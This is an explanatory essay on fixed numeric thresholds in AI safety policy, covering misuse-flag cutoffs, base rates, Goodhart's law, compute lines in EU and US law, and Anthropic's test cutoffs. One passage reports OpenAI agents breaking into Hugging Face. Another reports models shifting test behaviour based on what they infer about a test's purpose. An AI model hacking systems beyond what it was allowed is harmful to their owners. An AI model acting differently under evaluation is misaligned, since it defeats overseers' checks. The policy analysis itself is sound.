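# Fixed numeric thresholds that trigger review in AI safety policies, and where they fail

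## How a fixed trigger works and how it can fail

A trigger is a rule that starts a review or a safeguard when a stated condition holds. Very often the condition is that a number crosses a fixed value, called the cutoff. A bedside monitor sounds when a patient's heart rate leaves a set range. Meta acts against posts and advertisers when its software's confidence score for a rule violation is high enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The number usually measures a proxy, something people can observe that stands in for a harm they cannot observe directly or in time. AI companies use triggers to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards and which users' conversations a person should read.

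In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system for detecting misuse flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it. In a later letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company had banned the account for a violation. It had not referred the user to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was its standard for a referral. Months after the ban, the same person attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Hong Kong newspaper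 The Standard reported eight dead and 27 injured.

Systems like this one typically give each conversation a score and flag those above a cutoff, though O'Leary states neither number. A flagged case is then escalated to someone with authority to act on it. Here the automated system found the account, but the case did not meet OpenAI's criteria for referral to law enforcement, which were stated in words rather than numbers. OpenAI has since changed those criteria. O'Leary writes that they are now more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat, and that OpenAI would refer the same account today. Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the attack. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*,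 points out that the company gave no baseline. An outsider cannot tell whether the new criteria are better or only looser without knowing how many accounts OpenAI flagged and how many of the people it referred were dangerous.

### What a flag is worth

When harmful items are rare, most of a trigger's flags can be wrong even if it flags only a small share of the harmless ones. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million chats, posts or payments are harmful. That share, 0.1%, is the base rate. If the trigger catches 900 of the 1,000, its sensitivity, the share of harmful items it catches, is 90%. Suppose also that its specificity, the share of harmless items it leaves alone, is 99%. It then wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless items, which is 9,990. Reviewers therefore receive 10,890 flags, of which 900 are right. The share of flags that are right, called the positive predictive value, is about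 8%.

Now let the base rate rise to 1% and change nothing else.

| | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful items flagged | 900 | 9,000 |
| Harmless items flagged | 9,990 | 9,900 |
| Positive predictive value | about 8% | about 48% |
| Harmful items missed | 100 | 1,000 |

The cutoff has not changed and the classifier has not improved, but a reviewer who used to dismiss eleven out of twelve flags now confirms almost half. The number of cases the classifier misses has also grown tenfold, but the reviewer has no way of noticing this.

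Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the general formula. Writing "base" for the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base) / (sensitivity × base + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base))

Their example is a liver scan. In a group of patients of whom 75% had liver disease, 88% of abnormal scans correctly indicated disease. If 25% had the disease, the figure for the same scan would be 45%. They conclude that when a condition is very rare, many of the positive results in a general screening programme will inevitably be false.

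The arithmetic also helps in checking a vendor's claims. In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the number of abusive images found stays the same and flags fall to 52% of their previous number, the positive predictive value rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. That fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Of two early users, fal reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and invideo AI reported that one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures are hard to compare because they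 measure different events, and neither can be applied to a third platform without each platform's base rate.

Many cutoffs apply to a score that looks like a probability. Such a score is well calibrated if it matches how often harm occurs, so that 80% of the items scoring 0.8 turn out to be harmful. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives the medical example of 100 women with a predicted cancer risk of 30%, among whom doctors should expect to find 30 malignancies. If calibration is poor, a rule to act at 0.8 only selects the highest-scoring items, and how likely those are to be harmful is unknown.

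Calibration depends on the population as well as on the classifier. Suppose 80% of items scoring 0.8 are harmful when the base rate of harm is 1%. A score of 0.8 then raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 4:1, a factor of 396. If the base rate is 0.1% instead, and harmful and harmless items each look as they did before, the same score raises the odds from 1:999 to 396:999, a probability of about 28%. A company that kept its cutoff at 0.8 "to be 80% sure" would be wrong about most items scoring 0.8.

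Raising the cutoff also lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Wynants and colleagues tabulate this for a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. With a cutoff at 6% risk, the model detects 98% of cancers and correctly classifies 61% of benign tumours as benign. At 50%, it detects only 76% of cancers but correctly classifies 90% of benign tumours. A hospital can't choose a cutoff from these figures alone, because the choice also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

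### When a review pays

Let an item be harmful with probability p, and let the harm, if it happens, cost L. With no review the expected loss is pL. A review costs c and catches a share r of the harm, so with a review the expected total is c + p(1 − r)L. The review is worth having when that total is smaller:

c + p(1 − r)L < pL, which simplifies to p > c/(rL).

The sensible cutoff is therefore c/(rL). It falls when the harm is worse or the reviewer is better, and it rises when reviews cost more.

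Medicine has used reasoning of this kind for decades. The threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out, finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected utility. Wynants and colleagues write the cutoff in terms of the costs of the four possible outcomes:

t = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN)

FP, FN, TP and TN stand for false positive, false negative, true positive and true negative. For a review, the loss is c for a false positive, zero for a true negative, L for a false negative, and c + (1 − r)L for a true positive, where (1 − r)L is the harm that the reviewer fails to stop. Substituting these values reduces the formula to c/(rL).

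For the ovarian tumours, the statisticians set the harm of needless surgery at 5 and the benefit of needed surgery at 80, which puts the cutoff at 5/85, or 6%. They also tried the common method of choosing the cutoff with the fewest errors in the data. This gave 31%, because the method treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation. The model misses 12% of cancers at the 31% cutoff, compared with 2% at the 6% cutoff.

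A single cutoff cannot serve cases with different stakes. Suppose a review costs $5 and prevents 80% of the harm. For a scam that would cost its victim $100, the cutoff should be 5/80, or 6.25%. For a harm of $10,000, it should be 5/8,000, or 0.0625%. A platform that uses 6.25% for everything will ignore a $10,000 case with a 1% chance of being real, though a $5 review would have saved $80 on average. If it uses 0.0625% for everything, it will pay $5 to review a $100 case with a 1% chance of being real, and save an average of 80 cents. Any cutoff in between leads to both kinds of mistake. Doctors already adjust for the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat malaria on a fairly slim suspicion because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. A platform could set a separate cutoff for each kind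 of harm, or apply one cutoff to the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

The quality of the reviewer matters as much as the stakes. A rubber-stamp review almost always confirms the default outcome and adds no information, so its r is close to zero. With r at 0.01, the probability of the $100 scam would have to exceed 5, or 500%, before a review paid for itself. Once r falls below c/L, reviews cost more than they can be expected to save at any probability, so even a policy with a well-chosen cutoff is useless.

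In practice, c and r are harder to estimate than the formula suggests. c includes more than the reviewer's time. O'Leary's letter stresses the privacy of ordinary users, and a reviewer who reads an innocent user's chats intrudes on that privacy. Each review can also delay others. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists for specialists are long, each false alarm delays someone who needs care. r may depend on the cutoff, since a lower cutoff sends reviewers more false flags and leaves less time for each flag. The statisticians concede that reliable data on costs are rarely available even for surgery, and L is a guess for a catastrophe that has never happened.

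### How triggers go wrong

AI developers usually express the risk they will accept as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that these thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk, where other industries would state how likely and how severe the harm is. The proxy may track the harm well when a developer writes the policy but less well a year later.

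A model's behaviour in real use can also differ from what its test score predicts. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published by OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to things like warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests erred on the side of caution by making the models look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Whether a cutoff on such a score triggered a review would therefore depend partly on what the model inferred about the test's purpose. Anthropic, in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), accepts the general point that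 a safety claim can be no sounder than the test behind it.

Populations also change, and the base-rate table understates the problem because it holds sensitivity and specificity constant. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes, but notes that they can vary with the people tested. The variation is large for OpenAI's image classifier. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports from the company's own figures that the main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The sensitivity a platform gets therefore depends on whose images pass through it, and a single overall figure would hide which group the trigger protects least. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing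 the breakdown, which other makers of such classifiers have not done.

People also change their behaviour in response to a threshold. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from him through Keith Hoskin, who reworded it, to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997. The usual version of Goodhart's law today is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

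There are at least four ways for this to happen, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the proxy never matched the goal perfectly, so selecting hard on the proxy also selects for the mismatch. A basketball team that drafts on height alone will get some tall people who play badly.
- Extremal: selection pushes cases into a range where the old correlation no longer holds.
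- Causal: someone changes the proxy by a route that does nothing for the goal.
- Adversarial: people who know the measure arrange their conduct to suit it.

How much damage follows depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how often the measure and the goal disagree by a very large amount. With a cutoff, though, people only need to get the measure onto the right side of the line, not push it to an extreme.

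Some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat appeared to meet pollution limits because their auditors reported false readings. The law required yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had independent agencies repeat the readings, and found that in 29% of cases the auditor had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. In a summary of the work, Duflo and colleagues say auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%. Auditors reported nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, when the true share was 19%. Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements, since their average fee was 24,000 rupees and a full audit cost 40,000.

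The researchers then changed the terms for about half of the 473 plants. Each of these plants got a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent staff repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The experiment cannot show which of the changes caused the improvement, and reports under the new system still bunched slightly just below the limit. An AI developer that tests its own models against its own cutoff has much the same conflict of interest as a plant that pays its auditor.

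Missed cases below the threshold are the hardest failure to detect, because nobody examines them. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that prostate tumours overproduce, had this problem. Doctors generally took biopsies only from men with a high reading or a suspicious physical examination. Cancers in the other men never entered the data, which made the test look almost perfectly sensitive, according to CAP Today. When Rinaa Punglia and her team corrected for the missing biopsies, they estimated that the test missed 82% of tumours in men under 60 and 65% in older men, according to PBS (2003). Other researchers later took biopsies from 2,950 men whose readings had never passed the usual threshold of 4.0 and found cancer in 15% of them. Statisticians call this problem verification bias. In machine learning it is called selective labels, which *Target Recoverability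 under Selective Labels* (2026) defines as a case where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Finding missed cases requires reviewing some items below the threshold, which takes a lot of work when the base rate is low. In the example with a million items and a base rate of 0.1%, the 100 misses are among 989,110 unflagged items, so a reviewer sampling at random would have to read nearly 10,000 on average to find one. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold would take less work, but it would overlook harmful items with very low scores. Without such reviews, a miss is discovered only through the harm it causes. OpenAI did not learn that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account until after the attacker's name became public.

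Finding the cases a threshold misses also doesn't settle where to set it. *Prostate-specific antigen levels in the United States* estimates that if all American men aged 40 to 69 were screened, lowering the PSA cutoff from 4.0 to 2.5 would add 1.8 million men to the roughly 1.5 million already labeled abnormal. Yet only 0.9% of men in their sixties are expected to die of prostate cancer within ten years. The urologist Ian Thompson says in BMJ's *Study highlights insensitivity of PSA screening* that no cutoff gives the test both high sensitivity and high specificity in healthy men.

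### The case for a fixed number

Despite these problems, fixed thresholds are useful when experts cannot judge each case on its merits. Experts can rarely do so with a million items, and in an emergency they have no time. Wynants and colleagues are generally sceptical of cutoffs but accept that fixed risk groups help when doctors must sort patients quickly. According to Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, clinical guidelines often use round numbers because fixed thresholds are easy to apply and make treatment consistent.

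That convenience has a drawback, which the same researchers looked for in hospital records. Two standard scores for intensive-care patients use a cutoff of 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys. In the records, the risk of death peaks near this cutoff and then falls, although one would expect it to keep rising with creatinine. This is probably because the sickest patients get aggressive treatment and those somewhat less ill do not, but observational records cannot prove it. If so, some patients below the cutoff are dying because they do not get effective treatment.

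A numeric threshold also lets outsiders check whether it has been crossed. The researchers in Gujarat could say that 29% of reports were false because the standard was a number and a second engineer could repeat the reading. They could not have checked a finding that a plant was "reasonably clean" in the same way. AI policies do not yet make such checks easy. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that companies' capability thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. They propose common minimum thresholds, and derive those for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm.

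A company that fixes its cutoff in advance knows what will trigger a review and can hire staff for it, and its managers will find it awkward to exempt a case when a launch date is near. A phrase like "credible and imminent" makes exemptions easier. It also gives reviewers more freedom to catch cases a checklist would miss, such as a user who never mentions a target or a date, and OpenAI made its referral criteria more flexible for that reason some months before O'Leary wrote her letter. The two approaches can work in sequence, with a fixed number triggering a review and reviewers using judgement to decide what to do next. Even with a fixed limit, pressure can distort the measurements, as happened with the readings in Gujarat.

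Fixed thresholds do change, but the change is at least visible. In 2013 the American heart associations lowered the risk level at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease. A later guideline from the US Preventive Services Task Force raised it, and Wynants and colleagues, citing newer analyses of harms and benefits, think it is still too low.

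## The legal lines at 10^25 and 10^26 training operations

Lawmakers who wanted a fixed threshold for AI models have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. One of the two ways to calculate it starts from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

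The other way uses the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or piece of a word, in the text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the line in the EU AI Act but below the lines in California and New York, which are ten times higher.

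### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate the number of training operations before training starts, since it has to budget for the chips, but it can only test a model that already exists. Regulators can therefore hear about a model while it is still in training. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. Developers also have a reason not to evade the threshold, because cutting compute to stay under it will usually produce a weaker model. Since compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies.

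Training compute is only indirectly linked to danger. Under empirical patterns called scaling laws, a model's average prediction error falls as training compute grows. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. These are only tendencies, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

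The count also depends on which stages of training are included. Heim and Koessler found no standard method in 2024. They recommended counting only pretraining, the first and largest stage, because later stages such as fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes the computation used for everything a developer does before release to make the model more capable, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, but does not mention synthetic data.

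Even when the count includes later training stages, it can miss much of the ability they add. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise ability as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If these improvements add 1% to the count, a model at 10^25 operations stays at about 10^25 but performs like one at 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

### What each line triggers

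Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties began in August 2025.

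A provider can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria for designation include the model's size, its benchmark results and its reach, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation. The Commission can therefore correct classification errors in both directions if it notices them.

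California's law, SB 53, has no such routes. In force since January 2026, it defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases the model. It must also report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders cannot read them. The Attorney General can enforce SB 53 through civil penalties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish safety frameworks every year that describe how they identify, assess and reduce major risks (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

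New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 line. It requires reports of safety incidents within 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

The 10^26 threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to notify the US government of training runs above 10^26 operations, report how they protected the finished model, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

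In California, companies that cross the line mostly have to describe their own safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the state is meant to trust companies to design those practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies are then meant to verify their claims. That verification is still limited. Before passing the bill, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a standard a model must meet before release.

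An early test of the reporting duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The models may still have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 also defines in words which incidents count, and several of its categories require death or injury, so lowering the compute threshold would not change which incidents meet those definitions.

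### The forecast for 2028

A fixed line covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to estimate how many more. In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. They forecast these totals for the end of 2028:

| Line | Median | 90% interval |
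|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

They began with the total computing the world will devote to AI. One source put its growth at 3.4 times a year, while the historical record for training suggested 6.3 times. They weighted the first figure three times as heavily as the second, which gives a median of about 4.1 times a year, and added random variation around it. They then assumed that training models for release would take 40% of this computing in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to running models and research experiments.

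The researchers then divided the training share among models of different sizes. In the research group Epoch AI's data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, they found that most computing consistently went to the largest models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it. The researchers also had to guess how much of each year's total the single largest model would use, so they let this vary between 5% and 50%. The simulation then drew models at random in each size range until they had used up that range's share, and counted how many were above each line.

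The forecast may overcount the models under the EU's rules, because some developers will not offer their models in Europe and the Act may not cover image and video generators. It may also miss some, because companies that substantially modify someone else's model may take on duties of their own and the database leaves out obscure models. Kaplan's disclosure, which came 20 months later, gives another reason the forecast may be too high. The database relies on estimates for many models, and if outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute companies use, as Anthropic says they do for its models, fewer models may cross 10^26 than the forecast implies.

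Even the low end of the range would more than triple the number of models above the European line. Many of these models would be far behind the best models of 2028, but each would still require a notification, an evaluation and staff in Brussels to read the result. Kumar and Manning warn that governments that underestimate this growth may lack the staff to enforce their rules.

### Strong models below 10^26

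The 10^26 threshold can also fail in the opposite direction, by missing highly capable models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of ability. "In many cases they used considerably less," according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. The same post notes that the figure includes post-training, so Anthropic did not stay below the threshold by counting only the first stage of training.

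Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than larger training runs have. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, also reports his argument that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26, even if it did not limit how fast it did research. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it. But most of that computing would happen outside the training run that American laws measure.

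"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Kaplan did not say which models were above the line. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations, probably along with Opus 5.5, and that several earlier Opus models used less. If he is right, the line still covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses some that were close behind. One model above the line is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, so the company would have to publish a safety framework in any case. But the release reports and most of the incident reports concern only models that are themselves above 10^26. The law would fail more completely if a company reached the frontier without ever crossing the line, because that company would have no obligations under it.

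Anthropic has some stake in how lawmakers respond. According to 机器之心, it has been calling for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June 2026. This would cover more of its own models as well as its rivals', so the disclosure does not look like an attempt to escape regulation.

### How fast the line drifts

Efficiency has been improving for a long time. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, recalls that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to teach a network to recognise cats, and that a year later other researchers did it with two processor cores and four graphics chips. For recent models, Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. A developer would then need only a sixth as many operations after one year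 to reach the same ability, and a thirty-sixth after two:

10^26 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25, and 10^26 / 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be trained below even the European line of 10^25 in about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). The sixfold rate is an estimate and may not hold. If efficiency only tripled each year, this would take about 25 months, still short compared with the usual life of a law.

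One response is to count effective compute, which adjusts the raw number for better algorithms, as Anthropic's policy once did with a trigger at a fourfold increase. Another is to move the line. But the direction depends on what the line is for. If lawmakers want it to mark a constant level of ability, they have to lower it each year. If they want it to cover only the leading models, they have to raise it as the largest training runs grow, which Heim and Koessler put at about four times a year. Starting from 10^26, the two lines soon separate:

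| | Constant ability | Pace of the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

After two years, the two standards differ by a factor of nearly 600. A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations becomes too strict by one and too lax by the other, so the forecast and Kaplan's disclosure can both be right.

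Whether the line should rise or fall depends on whether a model's danger is absolute or relative to society's defences. If a certain level of skill is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, it stays dangerous when better models exist, and the line should fall. If defences improve along with the models, the same skills may become less dangerous, and the line can rise. Heim and Koessler list society's ability to cope with attacks among the reasons for moving a line, and they do not think the right direction is obvious. The right direction probably differs between kinds of harm. Software companies can fix a flaw once a model has found it, but there may be no similar remedy for a pathogen.

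### Hooker's critique and the case for a first filter

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds as governments have written them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She notes that no government justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these effects appear in models far below either threshold. Larger models also don't reliably perform better. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Counting training operations also leaves out inference-time compute, the computation a model does while answering, which can change its capabilities after training.

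She proposes that the line adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released that year, and that regulators replace compute alone with an index of several measures. Kumar and Manning tested something close to the first proposal, a line set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a workload that a regulator could plan for. But such a line rises when one company trains a very large model, and it would then miss efficient models like those Kaplan describes. Developers would also find it harder to know in advance whether a new model will be above the line.

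Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute should not determine which safeguards a model needs. They think it should serve as a first filter, used to direct regulators' attention and make companies investigate. Tests of the model's abilities should then determine the safeguards. Better measures exist, but developers cannot apply them early or cheaply enough to replace the filter. They also expected efficiency gains to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk.

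Hooker has been closer to the truth on the speed of change. A sixfold change each year is fast for a law that takes a year to amend, and frontier models were below the American line a little over two years after both papers appeared. This weakens the case for 10^26 more than the case for a first filter. A filter can tolerate many false alarms if the next step takes little effort, but nobody examines the models it lets through, so it has to be set low. That favours the European line, or a lower one, with duties that start small. At present the EU requires notification, evaluation and risk reduction at 10^25, which is a lot to ask of 165 models when many will turn out to be harmless. A lighter first step with an easier rebuttal would be closer to what Heim and Koessler recommend.

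The case for these thresholds also depends on having another way to catch the models they miss. The European Commission can designate a strong model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, but California officials have no similar power below 10^26. OpenAI has proposed using pretraining loss instead of training operations, though for AI companies' voluntary limits rather than for the scope of a law.

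### Who can change the numbers

The European line is still at 10^25, but the Commission can change it without a new law. Article 51 lets it do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the line.

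In California, only the Legislature can change the compute threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and legislators decide whether to adopt them. Moses says a California bill ordinarily takes effect the following January, and a faster start usually needs a two-thirds vote. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the ability a new threshold was meant to capture may need far less compute by the time the threshold applies.

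The California Legislature knew that its 10^26 threshold would leave gaps. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The legislators do not seem to have expected gaps among the leading companies' newest models. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in early 2026, before it took effect, to bring it closer to SB 53, but kept the threshold at 10^26.

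Several proposals from 2026 would rely less on compute. A proposed California ballot measure, which the Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed in January, would create a commission that could define its own capability threshold. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing both during training and before release, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act the same month. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as adding a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that build their own successors. The bill has not passed, and neither California proposal is law.

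## Anthropic's test-score cutoffs, 2023 to 2026

Since September 2023, Anthropic has used tests of its models' abilities to decide which safeguards they need, the approach that Heim and Koessler later recommended. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs (Anthropic, 2023). Its models were then at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3's stronger protections against theft and misuse if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe or showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It committed to pause training or delay the release if it could not provide the safeguards a model needed.

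Only self-replication had a numeric cutoff. Anthropic planned to give the model tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, and listed five examples, such as adding an administration page to a web-programming toolkit. The model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and would reach the cutoff if it passed at least half the tasks. Ten tries is generous, but Anthropic reasoned that a model which succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily until it succeeds far more often. The rule catches even weaker models than that. If a model succeeds on a share p of its tries, its chance of passing the task is

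1 − (1 − p)^10

which is 65% when p is 10%, and still about 52% when p is 7%.

Anthropic would run the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the cutoff low enough that a model reaching it would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model scoring just under the cutoff could have almost four times the effective compute by the next test, which would leave room for a further 1.5-fold increase (6/4) if training continued while staff ran the tests. This works only if the full buffer is sixfold. In the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic conceded that the science of testing was too immature to say precisely how large a buffer it needed.

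### Cutoff or early warning

In a 2024 report on its tests of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic called the 50% cutoff a "yellow line". Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, saw this as a quiet change of policy. He read the 2023 text to mean that a model that passed half the tasks was an ASL-3 model and needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic now seemed to treat the same score as only an early warning, without having formally amended the policy. Claude 3 Opus had not reached the cutoff, so the safeguards it needed were not in dispute.

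In a reply to Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), an Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy explained that the company used "red line" for a dangerous ability and "yellow line" for the score beyond which staff could no longer rule that ability out. Another commenter checked the documents and found that the red line was success on half of a whole class of tasks, and that the five tasks in the policy were only examples of that class. On that reading Anthropic had not changed the rule, and Stein-Perlman withdrew his claim that it had. The confusion was understandable, because Anthropic had described the 50% figure in one place as the definition of ASL-3 and in another as a conservative cutoff that already included the safety buffer.

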